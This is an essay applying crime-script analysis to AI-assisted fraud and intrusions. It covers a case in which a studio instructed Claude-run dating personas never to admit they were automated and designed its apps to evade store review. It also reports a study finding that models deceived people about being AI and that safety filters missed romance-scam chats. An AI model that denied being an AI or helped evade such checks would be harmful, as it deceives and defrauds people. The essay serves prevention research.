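# Crime scripts and situational prevention against AI-assisted crime: where to intervene, and how refusals compare

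## Crime as a sequence of steps, and what refusals are meant to do

Crime-script analysis is a criminological method for describing how offenders commit a specific kind of crime, step by step, including the people, tools and places each step needs. Situational crime prevention reduces crime by changing the immediate opportunity for it rather than the offender's character or motives. Analysts combine the two by writing a script and then looking for an intervention point, a step at which an identifiable party such as a bank, web host or shop could block, slow or expose the crime. Criminologists developed both methods on crimes like robbery and car theft. Offenders now also use AI models to write messages to victims, imitate voices or produce code, and the companies that build these models rely heavily on having them refuse harmful requests. A refusal blocks a crime at one step, and a script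 can help determine whether that is the best step to block.

### Cornish's proposal

The criminologist Derek Cornish introduced the crime script in 1994 in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He took the concept from cognitive science, where Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had used it in the 1970s to explain how people and computer programs understand stories. The standard example is a restaurant visit: enter, wait to be seated, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay, leave. Earlier events make later ones possible, and a reader who knows the sequence can fill in what a story leaves out. Cornish wanted analysts to use such sequences to study crime, so that a gap in what they knew about a car theft, for example, would show up as a missing step.

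A scene is one step of a crime script, such as preparation, contact with the victim or cash-out (turning the proceeds into money the offender can safely spend). A role is a part someone plays in a scene. Victims have roles too, though they play them unwittingly or against their will. A facilitator is a tool, service or person that a scene depends on. Cornish's examples are guns and cars. In a fraud, facilitators would include email accounts and money mules, people whose bank accounts receive and forward stolen money. A track is one variant of a script. The restaurant script has a fast-food track and a cafeteria track, and invoice fraud has one track that uses email and another that uses a cloned voice.

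Tracks are the most specific level of a hierarchy. Mugging on the subway is a track of robbery from the person, which belongs to robbery, which belongs to theft of property. Cornish advised analysts to start with actual instances and be slow to generalise, because two tracks that look alike may call for different measures. He also offered a "universal script" of standard scenes as a guide. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a script analysis of an online fraud in which offenders sell sexual images while posing as the person in them, lists nine scenes. The offender prepares, enters the setting, waits for the right conditions or creates them, takes the steps that lead up to the main act, carries it out, deals with the aftermath and leaves, with the middle stages divided further. The universal script helps researchers examine every stage, including those that offenders do not think to mention.

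Cornish argued that knowing how a crime happens can help prevent it, even if nobody knows why people commit it. Criminal justice agencies had a poor record of changing motives, whereas crimes depend on doors, forms and payment systems that somebody can alter. An altered door or form constrains everyone who tries it, so nobody has to identify the offender first. Designers of preventive measures had also been working from fragments of the process, so they had concentrated on a few obvious moments, such as the choice of target. Police officers investigating stolen cars, for instance, gave more attention to how thieves disguised the vehicles, which bears on detection, than to information that might have prevented the thefts. Motive still matters for telling scripts apart. A joyrider and a thief who exports cars both steal a car, but they want different things from it, and an analyst who confuses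 the two scripts will pick the wrong measure.

Scripts also change, because offenders work in hostile surroundings and have to improvise. Cornish illustrated this with "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, which has five main scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If offenders can play each scene in two ways, they have 2⁵ = 32 possible routes to the same result. If the police block one of the two ways of concealing a car, 16 routes remain. If they block both, none does. Where offenders have *n* ways of playing a scene, blocking one leaves (*n* − 1)/*n* of the routes open, which is half when *n* is 2 and 95 per cent when *n* is 20. A scene whose facilitators are scarce and hard to replace is a bottleneck, and blocking it limits the whole crime. The count is crude, since it treats every route as equally good, and Cornish pointed out that only some combinations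 work and that offenders settle on a few tried ones. In this count, the number of routes a block removes depends on how many substitutes offenders have for what is blocked, regardless of where the scene falls in the sequence.

### Opportunity, and five ways to reduce it

Situational prevention draws on two theories. The rational choice perspective, which Cornish developed with Ronald Clarke, treats offenders as people pursuing ordinary ends such as money or status, who weigh effort, risk and reward, often hastily and on poor information. It separates the slow process of becoming involved in crime from the quick decisions offenders make during a particular crime, and situational prevention aims at the quick decisions. Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, holds that a predatory crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable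 guardian is present. Cohen and Felson attributed much of the rise in American household burglary during the 1960s to homes left empty by day and televisions light enough to carry, without assuming that people had become more criminal. Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) proposed adding facilitators to the list of what a crime requires. It also noted that offenders interviewed by researchers attend far more to the immediate chance of being caught than to the punishment that might follow.

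Clarke defined situational measures as ones that target a highly specific form of crime, change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, enlarged the scheme to 25 techniques under five headings. Fraud supplies an example for each, four of them from Clarke's collection of cases:

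- **Raise the effort.** Sweden introduced identification procedures for cheques, and reported cheque fraud fell dramatically.
- **Raise the risk.** An electronics retailer in New Jersey rewarded cashiers who spotted forged or stolen credit cards, which helped to cut its annual losses from card fraud by nearly $1 million.
- **Cut the reward.** Swedish authorities began to cross-check by computer the incomes that welfare claimants declared, so that understating an income was less likely to pay. Welfare fraud fell.
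- **Reduce provocation.** The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists fixed cab fares, which leave driver and passenger nothing to dispute.
- **Remove excuses.** Australian stores began to demand a receipt before giving a refund, and refund fraud dropped markedly. A customer could no longer plead that the rules were vague.

The taxi example is the weakest of the five. Clarke had earlier cited the flat $30 fare from Kennedy airport to Manhattan, meant to prevent drivers from cheating visitors, as an example of setting rules, which belongs under removing excuses. One measure can evidently fit two headings, so the headings are more useful for thinking up measures than for classifying them. Cornish and Clarke added provocation in response to Richard Wortley, who had argued that a situation can create the motive for a crime as well as the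 opportunity. They doubted that this mattered much for offenders who arrive already intending to offend. Professional fraudsters are presumably of that kind, so effort, risk and reward should matter most in preventing their crimes.

These examples are selected, since they come from a book presented as a collection of successes. Clarke also reported failures, such as French banks' chip cards, which lost their protection once offenders learned to disable the chip by stamping on it. By his account, situational measures usually reduce a problem without eliminating it, though reductions of more than half are common. Evaluators still have to check for displacement, where offenders merely move to another target or method.

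### Kill chains and attack catalogues

Computer security has its own step-by-step models, which developed with little contact with criminology. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, found the two bodies of research still largely separate. Two of the security models are similar enough to crime scripts that they could be confused with them.

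In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, set out the cyber kill chain. They adapted the term from American military targeting and divided an intrusion into a computer network into seven phases, in fixed order. The intruder researches a target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious file (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery), triggers it (exploitation), plants software that keeps the way in open (installation), connects that software to a remote server (command and control), and finally carries out their goal, typically copying data out (actions on objectives). The intruder has to complete every phase, so blocking any one of them stops the intrusion. The analysts add that an intruder with a new exploit against which no defence exists can still fail if they reuse a delivery route or a server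 that the defenders already block. This bears on AI because even a great improvement at one step is of little use to an offender who is stopped at another.

Hutchins and colleagues listed situational crime prevention among related work, but their chain is narrower than a crime script. It describes a single family of crime from the viewpoint of the organisation defending the network. It stops when the data leaves, so it doesn't cover who buys the data or how the intruder gets paid.

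MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques used in intrusions. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013 and released it publicly in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). A tactic is the reason for an action, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of doing it. Unlike the stages of the kill chain, the tactics have no order, and an intrusion may not involve all of them (MITRE, *Frequently Asked Questions*). An analyst can therefore use ATT&CK's terms to describe the scenes of a script, but has to find the order, the roles and the facilitators elsewhere.

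In April 2026 MITRE published the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), a counterpart to ATT&CK for fraud. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, explain that ATT&CK did not cover how fraudsters prepare accounts, manipulate transactions and extract value. F3 adds two tactics to cover this: "positioning", which is what an offender does after getting in to set up the fraud, and "monetization", which is converting stolen assets into usable funds. These additions bring F3 closer to a fraud script than anything else in security. However, according to Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)*, the first release covers financial fraud as banks see it, and includes a technique only if the institution can see its effects during the incident. A crime script can include a separate scene for a step the bank cannot see, such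 as an offender drafting a message with a chatbot at home.

### Refusals, classifiers and bans

A refusal is a model declining a request, either because developers trained it to turn down requests of that kind, such as one for a fake message from a bank, or because a classifier stops the exchange. A classifier is a separate automated check that reads requests or outputs and flags or blocks prohibited ones, regardless of what the model would have written. An account ban removes a customer's access to the model after the provider catches them misusing it, whereas a refusal blocks a single answer. A refusal-focused policy is a rule or safety programme that prevents misuse mainly by making models decline harmful requests, though it may also provide for bans.

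Refusals are a situational measure. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists controlling tools, for example by limiting spray-paint sales to juveniles, and discouraging imitation, for example by censoring details of how offenders operate. A model that declines to explain how a fraud works partly does both. The makers of a refusal-focused policy choose one intervention point in advance for very different crimes, whereas a script analyst would choose a point for each crime.

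Refusals have the advantage of acting early and on every user of a model at once. A developer's change to the model takes effect before any user has contacted a victim, and it requires nothing from banks or police. Hutchins and colleagues argued for early action on similar grounds, because defenders who act only in the late phases face an intruder who is already inside the network.

One advantage of a later block is that it works whatever tool the offender used. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer without knowing whether the message behind it came from a well-guarded commercial model, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision) or a person typing. In terms of Cornish's car-theft example, a refusal by one model removes one way of playing one scene, while the hold catches every track that passes through that bank. The hold does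 nothing about crimes in which no money moves. Much of the disagreement is therefore factual and depends on how many substitutes an offender has for a model that refuses, and how much worse they are.

*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) repeats a useful division of crimes into those committed with AI, against AI and by AI. The comparison between refusals and later blocks covers only the first kind, in which people use AI to commit crimes, so it excludes AI systems acting without a human offender.

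One intervention point is better than another if a measure there prevents more harm for the same burden on legitimate users, after subtracting the harm offenders go on to do by other means. The burden is easy to overlook. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a standard Windows command that intruders run to learn about the network they have entered. Administrators run the same command to fix faulty connections, so a security team that raised an alarm at every use would overwhelm its analysts with innocent cases. Similarly, both fraudsters and honest businesses write polite reminders about unpaid invoices, and a bank that delays payments to stop fraud also delays those of honest customers. The question to be tested is therefore for which crimes working through the script reveals a step where a block prevents more harm than refusals do, for the same burden on legitimate users.

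## Writing the script: sources, steps and a worked case

To write a crime script, an analyst chooses one narrowly defined crime, gathers evidence about it and lays out its scenes in order. The analyst then lists the people, facilitators and decisions in each scene, marks the alternative tracks, and names who could intervene at each point. Few researchers explain how they did this. Hashem Dehghanniri and Hervé Borrion reviewed the literature on crime scripts from 1994 to 2016 and found that they had become more popular, especially in the last decade of that period. But in the doctoral thesis that contains the review, *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, Dehghanniri judged that many published scripts rest largely on their writers' intuition. Two scripts of online fraud, one on eWhoring and one on Dutch phishing networks, are documented in enough detail to serve as models.

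### Choosing the crime

A script of "online fraud" would be too broad to use. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* (Leclerc and Morgenthaler, 2023) reviewed 19 studies whose scripts differ greatly in scope. Sõmer, Hallaq and Watson divided cybercrime as a whole into preparation, execution and monetisation. These stages fit almost any crime committed for profit, so they give a bank or a web host nothing to act on. Loggen and Leukfeldt studied only phishing for access to bank accounts in the Netherlands. Their script includes the victim's bank card, the code that confirms a transfer and the money mule's account. A bank provides each of these and could change how it works.

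The definition of the crime should fit into one sentence that gives the offender's aim, the victim and the means. For example, a company charges people to chat with automated personas they believe are human. If two cases need different sentences, they probably need separate scripts, or at least separate tracks.

Researchers who model romance scams, for example, draw the boundary in different places. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025), in *Love as Bait*, compared ten earlier models of the crime, which had from a few stages up to 16. Some researchers found no sextortion (threats to publish a victim's intimate pictures) and left it out, while others made it central. The models covered different variants and were built with different methods, and many left out how the scammer gathers information about the victim or how the scam ends. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan merged them with evidence from 50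 studies into a script of nine scenes.

### Evidence, and what each source misses

Court files describe roles and money well, because prosecutors have to prove who did what and where the proceeds went. Loggen and Leukfeldt worked from 93 Dutch court transcripts. Such files cover only offenders the police caught, and the police hear of only a minority of frauds. According to the security company Bitdefender, around half of Dutch fraud victims in 2024 told their bank, but only a fifth went to the police. A bank's fraud department therefore sees many cases that never reach a court. Police files can add detail, though often about a single group. In an earlier study, Leukfeldt used phone taps and interviews with the investigators to reconstruct how one phishing organisation worked.

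Offenders can explain their decisions, such as why they gave up on a target, but experienced offenders leave things out without meaning to. Cornish explained this with a theory from cognitive science that people first learn a skill as many small, explicit steps, which merge with practice until people perform them almost automatically and no longer recall them easily. An interviewer who asks about each scene in turn should therefore learn more than one who asks for the whole story. Researchers who cannot reach offenders sometimes interview specialists instead. *Examining the cyclical nature of crimes*, for example, uses interviews with security experts to script data theft from company networks. Experts know what intruders did inside the networks they investigated, but they have to infer what the intruders were thinking.

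Forum posts are one of the few sources that offenders write for each other. Alice Hutchings and Sergio Pastrana based their script in *Understanding eWhoring* on 297 tutorial threads from Hackforums, a large underground forum. The threads contained 6,519 posts by 2,401 members. Hutchings and Pastrana found no prosecutions for this fraud, so they could not have used court files. Forum members plagiarised some of the tutorials and called others false, and they advised each other to keep the most profitable methods secret. Some of the advice is also advertising, because people who sell packs of images gain when newcomers take up the fraud.

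Victims can describe the contact and the payment, but little of what comes before or after. Choi and Lee used victims' accounts on South Korean websites to script fraud by text message. Their script begins with offenders buying personal data and uploading a malicious app. Victims would not have seen either step, so evidence for those steps has to come from other sources or from inference. Other victims never report the crime because they don't know they were deceived or are too embarrassed.

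AI providers' reports are the newest source. A provider can read the instructions an offender gave a model, which victims never see and police may not recover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) draws on such material from users of Claude, the company's family of models. But Anthropic chose its cases as the most notable and novel, and warned that they were not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common a track is. A provider also cannot follow a crime once it leaves the provider's service, and it learns nothing about offenders who use no AI or run an open-weight model on their own machines. Scripts based on providers' reports alone would therefore make every offender appear to depend on a provider, which matters for a comparison with refusals.

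Cornish recommended combining offenders' accounts with other sources into a fuller script. This works best when the sources have different gaps. A step described in both a court file and a forum tutorial is better supported than one described in two court files, since police may have caught the offenders in both files through the same mistake.

### Laying out the scenes

Cornish's universal script now serves as a checklist. Hutchings and Pastrana sorted everything in the tutorials under its nine headings:

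1. **Preparation:** learn the method from tutorials.
2. **Entry:** obtain a pack of images, typically for about $20 if it isn't free.
3. **Precondition:** invent a name and a backstory, and open accounts for email, chat and payment.
4. **Instrumental precondition:** find customers on dating sites, in chatrooms or through classified advertisements.
5. **Instrumental initiation:** negotiate a price.
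6. **Instrumental actualization:** receive the payment.
7. **Doing:** send the images, or play recorded video as if it were live.
8. **Post-condition:** block the customer, or keep them paying.
9. **Exit:** turn the payment balance or gift cards into spendable money.

The case doesn't fit the checklist perfectly. The payment comes before the scene labelled "doing", although taking it could equally count as the main act of a fraud. Mislabelling a scene does little harm, but omitting one can hide an intervention point. Without the checklist, an analyst could easily start with the first message to a customer and overlook the trade in stolen images. In response to that trade, Hutchings and Pastrana proposed, among other measures, a shared list of digital fingerprints that websites could use to block known pictures.

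Within each scene, the analyst lists people, facilitators and decisions. In the eWhoring tutorials, for example, an offender who takes payment through PayPal must decide whether to verify the account. Verification ties the account to a real bank account or card, and so to a real name. An unverified account can carry a false name, but PayPal limits transfers from it and is more likely to flag it. Hutchings and Pastrana also recorded what forum members complained about in each scene. These complaints show which obstacles already cause offenders trouble. Many members, for instance, struggled when the classified-advertising site Craigslist asked them to verify a telephone number.

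A crime script can loop back to earlier scenes. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found that most of the earlier models assumed a fixed order, although scammers often return to an earlier stage when a victim hesitates. *Examining the cyclical nature of crimes* presents its script of data theft as a loop. An analyst who drew such a script as a straight line would miss that a measure at a repeated scene has several chances to stop the same crime.

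### Marking the tracks and naming who could act

The Dutch phishing script shows how to mark tracks. As Leclerc and Morgenthaler describe it, both tracks begin when a group forms and obtains phishing websites, messages and forged documents. In the card track, offenders then prepare to steal bank cards, while in the transfer track they recruit money mules. In both tracks, they next contact victims and steal their personal information. The tracks then separate again. In the card track, offenders obtain the victim's card and withdraw cash. In the transfer track, they usually phone the victim, pose as bank employees and ask for a verification code. They send the money to a mule's account or to a company, and then withdraw it or collect the goods it paid for. The tracks meet at the end, when the group resells any goods and spends the proceeds.

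Closing mule accounts would therefore disrupt the transfer track but not the card track, while a measure against phishing websites would affect both. An analyst who had studied only transfer cases would overrate the mule account as an intervention point. The script should also record timing. Leukfeldt and Kleemans, in *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention*, found that networks take the money out of mule accounts as soon as possible, so a bank that wants to stop them there has to act before the withdrawal.

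The last step is to name who would have to act in each scene. "Improve account checks" is incomplete until the analyst says who would do the checking and why they would bother. Hutchings and Pastrana found this a recurring difficulty. A website that bears none of the cost of a fraud may consider verification too expensive, and some sites might welcome accounts that show attractive women. They also asked whom each measure would harm by mistake. Automatic detection of offenders' advertisements, for example, could remove those of genuine sex workers.

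### A worked case: the dating apps of GTG-15001

Anthropic uses the label GTG-15001 for an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run AI personas on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. About three in four profiles in the feed for users in the United States were AI personas. The rest belonged to gig workers, who earned money for each message, video call and social media follow.

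Messages and matches used up a quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins. On these figures, the personas produced at most about 94 messages per user over the fortnight. Because the studio sold conversation, its message count is closer to a measure of sales than it would be in an ordinary romance scam, but it does not show how many users paid.

The studio reached the models through a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts that hide the customers' identities. The table sets out the case under the nine headings. "Unknown" marks something Anthropic did not report, and "inferred" marks a party that Anthropic did not mention but that would probably be involved. The last column lists whoever controls something the scene needs, whether or not they knew about the fraud.

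| Scene | What the studio did | People and facilitators | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Obtained access to AI models and rotated it among many accounts | Resellers in China, throwaway customer organisations, a proxy server in the US | Anthropic and the other model developers |
| Entry | Built the apps and designed them to pass store review, with a special interface for reviewers and varied code to hide that the apps were related | Claude, listings in the app stores | Apple and Google, as store operators |
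| Precondition | Created personas and their pictures, recruited workers by invitation and set up a server | An image-editing model, a web app for workers, Google Cloud | The image model's developer; Google, as host |
| Instrumental precondition | Mixed personas and workers in one feed and faked likes and visitors; how users first found the apps is unknown | The feed, a marketing website | The store operators; advertising companies (inferred) |
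| Instrumental initiation | Instructed Claude to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages and never to admit that it was automated | Claude and the studio's standing instructions to it | Anthropic |
| Instrumental actualization | Had workers make video calls and follow users on social media, and tracked users who suspected a bot | Gig workers, pre-recorded video, a second AI model that suggested replies | Social media companies; the second model's developer |
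| Doing | Sold refills of the quota, with a route to outside payment processors that it could hide during store review | In-app coins, a browser inside the app | The store operators; payment processors; card issuers (inferred) |
| Post-condition | Kept conversations going so that users spent more; how it handled complaints and refunds is unknown | Claude, gig workers | Anthropic; card issuers and consumer-protection agencies (inferred) |
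| Exit | Let workers cash out above a low threshold; how the studio collected its own takings is unknown | Payment accounts (inferred) | Payment processors and banks (inferred) |

Most of the unknowns concern money or the time before a user opened the app, neither of which a model provider would normally see. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), noted that Anthropic had not named the studio, or disclosed how much users lost or whether any had gone to the police. To fill in the table, an analyst would need records from the payment processors and complaints from users. Without them, nobody can say whether payment is a bottleneck in this crime, because the studio may have used one processor that would be hard to replace, or a dozen.

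Knowledge of the fraud was also split among several companies. In Anthropic's judgement, the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any single exchange. Store reviewers saw an app with its outside payment route hidden. A processor would presumably have seen small payments to a dating service. Each could have acted more easily if it had known what another knew, so sharing information is itself a measure to consider. After the fraud was discovered, Anthropic banned the accounts, gave Apple and Google details of how the apps evaded review, and informed the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

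This case needs its own track because it differs from the usual romance scam. In Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan's script, scammers find victims on someone else's dating site and move them to a private channel. Once they have won the victim's trust, they typically invent an emergency and ask for money. The GTG-15001 studio owned the dating site, so it had no need to lure anyone away from it, and it charged for the conversation itself. A dating site that deletes fake profiles, or a bank that questions an unusually large transfer, can interrupt the usual scam but would have had little effect here. The studio also designed its apps around evading store review, which plays no part in a scam run from a false profile on an honest site.

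The gig workers look like the most promising bottleneck. Customers in the eWhoring tutorials also demanded proof that the woman was real, and offenders sent doctored photographs or recorded video. The studio used some recorded video too, but it paid people to make live calls, which Claude could not do. These workers take longer to replace than accounts. However, it is unknown how hard the studio found it to recruit them, and targeting them would lose its advantage over targeting accounts if AI video became good enough for live calls.

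### Common errors and how to find them

In 2013, Borrion proposed twelve criteria for judging a script, including completeness, traceability, precision and the treatment of uncertainty. Several common errors violate one of these criteria, and each error has a recognisable sign.

A script is too general if the entry in its last column is "platforms" or "the authorities", or would suit many other crimes equally well. In that case, the analyst has described a category of crime and should go back to actual cases.

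Guessed steps are harder to spot, because a plausible guess reads like a finding. An analyst can make them visible by recording the source beside every step and marking each inference, as the table does with the advertising companies. Users must have heard of the apps somehow, but the studio may never have bought an advertisement, so an analyst should not recommend a measure based on that entry.

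Scripts based only on caught offenders overstate whatever got them caught. Anthropic could find GTG-15001 only because the studio used Claude. The company says that broader detection of account abuse often disrupts such accounts, since most came through Chinese proxy networks. A studio that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would need no reseller and would not appear in Anthropic's records. The preparation row may therefore describe only studios that bought access to commercial models. If every case behind a script came to light in the same way, the script may have this error.

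An analyst can check whether a script treats one track as if it were all of them by trying to trace a new case through it. A Dutch case in which the offenders obtained the victim's bank card would not fit a script based on transfers to mules, which would show that the script is missing a track. Leclerc and Morgenthaler found that many of the studies they reviewed identified only a few stages or strategies, so an analyst who borrows a published script should run this test before relying on it.

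Another safeguard is to have a second analyst script the case separately. In one experiment, Dehghanniri collected 21 scripts of the same filmed shop robbery and sorted their steps into forty kinds of activity. The scripts tended to cover the key stages but varied greatly in completeness. Comparing two versions should show each analyst steps that they had missed.

In another experiment, participants wrote crime scripts from a film of three offenders stealing a man's bank card and PIN. One group was given a purpose concerning cash machines, another a purpose concerning CCTV, and a third was the control. Participants who knew the purpose tended to choose details they thought relevant to it and ignore others. Dehghanniri concluded that analysts should know the purpose in advance because their scripts will then be more useful to whoever requested them. That is sensible when somebody has already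 decided where to intervene, but risky when the aim is to compare intervention points. An analyst at an AI company who wants to know where the model could have refused will probably write a detailed conversation scene and a thin payment scene, and a bank's analyst may well do the opposite. Analysts who want a fair comparison should therefore describe every scene in equal detail before anyone proposes a measure.

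## Marking the steps that AI makes cheaper

Once the scenes are written out, the analyst marks what AI changes in each one. It may lower the offender's costs, raise the chance of success or make no difference. A fraudster who translates messages with a chatbot saves the price of a translator, and if the translation is also better than one they could have afforded, more victims may reply. AI doesn't change the cost of paying a money mule. The analyst should record cost and success separately because they need different evidence. Offenders' wages and working hours are evidence about cost, but measuring success requires comparing attempts made with AI to similar attempts made without it.

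The analyst then asks whether the offender could manage the scene without AI. Uplift is how much more harm an offender can do with AI than without it. An offender who is refused can still do whatever they would have done without AI, so refusals can prevent at most the uplift. Suppose a gang would have stolen $100,000 without AI but steals $120,000 with a chatbot. Refusals that never failed would prevent $20,000 of the loss, while a bank that stopped every payment would prevent all of it. Refusals could prevent as much as the bank only if the gang could not have committed the crime at all without AI. Counting how often offenders use AI doesn't measure uplift, since people also use it for things they could easily do themselves.

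### Expensive steps and scarce steps

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, compared the phases of the cyber kill chain by the resources each one takes. Ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and money that each phase of 13 past attacks would take without AI. On average, weaponization took about 36 per cent of the resources and reconnaissance 19 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues call any phase that needs at least a tenth of the total a "bottleneck", and they tested AI models on the skills those phases require. This is a sensible way to find where automation could save an attacker the most. But it can miss a bottleneck in the script analyst's sense, which is a phase that depends on a few people whom the offender would struggle to replace, because such a phase may take little time or money. It can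 also include phases that need a lot of labour that almost anyone could supply.

Bank-password theft shows the difference. American banks reimburse customers for unauthorised transfers and can usually reverse them, so a thief with a password needs a mule to receive the money and send it on irreversibly. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, cited an estimate that stolen credentials outnumbered the available mules by as much as 10,000 to one. Sellers on underground markets asked for at most 5 per cent of an account's balance for its credentials. Nobody had observed a completed sale, but it is hard to see why thieves would ask so little if they could easily get the money out themselves.

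Suppose thieves have a million passwords and 100 money mules, each of whom can handle one transfer. They can complete 100 thefts. That number stays the same if AI doubles their supply of passwords or a defender makes half the passwords useless, but removing 50 of the mules cuts it to 50.

Real offenders have more room to adapt than this. With more passwords to choose from, they can pick the accounts with the most money, and they can use what they save to recruit mules. AI could also help with the recruiting, which is largely a matter of persuading people that a fake job is real. A different step can therefore become the one that limits the crime, so an analyst has to mark the script again when the tools change. A step that AI has made easier is a good place to intervene if its difficulty used to limit the crime, because taking the AI away restores that limit. If something else was the limit,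 taking the AI away does little more than inconvenience offenders.

### Romance-baiting scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts a victim by text message for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in South-East Asia, largely with trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 (115 low-level scammers and 30 people in senior or specialist posts), as well as five victims. They divide the crime into three stages. In the Hook, workers message large numbers of strangers and drop the poor prospects. In the Line, they build trust. In the Sinker, the syndicate extracts the money.

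The Hook and the Line took up 87 per cent of the staff in a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The researchers reconstructed the division from workers' sketches of the floor plan and from staffing data that personnel officers confirmed. The other 13 per cent handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technology. The 87 per cent measures how much labour AI might one day replace, but it does not show which stage limits the syndicate's income.

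From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in rough drafts to polish, messages to translate and chat histories to answer, which made each worker more productive. Nobody reported a compound that had automated the whole Line. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model.

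Until recently, the syndicates managed these two stages without AI. Workers copied and pasted from scripts, and standard training let newcomers start without experience. Conversation would be a bottleneck by Rodriguez and colleagues' definition, since it takes far more than a tenth of the labour, but the syndicates could replace the people who did it, by coercion if necessary. Languages may be an exception. Workers used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Portuguese, Italian and other languages, and older translation software might be a poor substitute in a compound without speakers of those languages.

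There are evidently far fewer Sinkers, who handle the extraction, than people who chat. In 127 of the 145 interviews, insiders described a systematic hand-over between workers, and they said that only senior specialists handled the extraction, because a mistake there could waste weeks of grooming. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing this step even if software takes over the earlier ones. The interviews do not establish how hard these specialists are to replace.

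Gressel and colleagues also tested in a trial whether AI would raise the success rate of the Line. They told volunteers they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, but one of the two was an AI agent. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and planning, and it added typing errors, delays and unprompted check-ins. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46 per cent (about ten people) complied with the AI and 18 per cent (about four) with the human. Volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy (p = 0.007).

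The compliance gap amounts to six people, and some of it may be due to differences in the requests. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its persona had claimed two days earlier to be helping a friend improve. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing savings, and the volunteers had agreed in advance to keep talking, so the trial did not test whether an AI can hold a stranger's attention in the Hook. The trial is good evidence that an AI agent could pass as human for a week and win trust, but weak evidence for any particular increase in a syndicate's takings. Both models were old by late 2026, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse at conversation, though their safeguards may differ.

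The safeguards of the time did little to stop this use. Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model whether it was an AI, using five versions of the question 20 times each. None of the 300 answers identified the model as an AI. The researchers then generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues, covering only the Hook and the Line, and ran them through three filters that companies offer to software developers. The table gives the share of dialogues in which each filter flagged at least one message.

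| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-sales scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for instance, had classed a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore count the detection rate as zero.

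OpenAI and Google built their filters to detect abusive language, and the filters missed the other scams too, so the result is less damning for them than it sounds. Llama Guard 3 is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, in which the fraudster threatens the victim and demands money, but none of the romance-baiting, in which the messages are friendly and the demand comes later. A newer filter might do better, and a provider that examines a whole account has more evidence than a single message contains. But in this crime, the scenes that AI makes cheaper are also the ones in which the text looks most innocent.

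### Intrusions into computer networks

The largest set of cases for network intrusions comes from the AI provider Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each account's requests to Claude by MITRE ATT&CK technique, which gave 13,873 observed actions.

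Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare. Malware development appeared in 560 accounts (67 per cent). Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used Claude for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Four tactics from the later part of an intrusion (lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, copying data out and causing damage) made up less than 9 per cent of all the actions.

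Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the offender, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, since a company that learns to recognise dangerous accounts will ban more of them even if offenders haven't changed.

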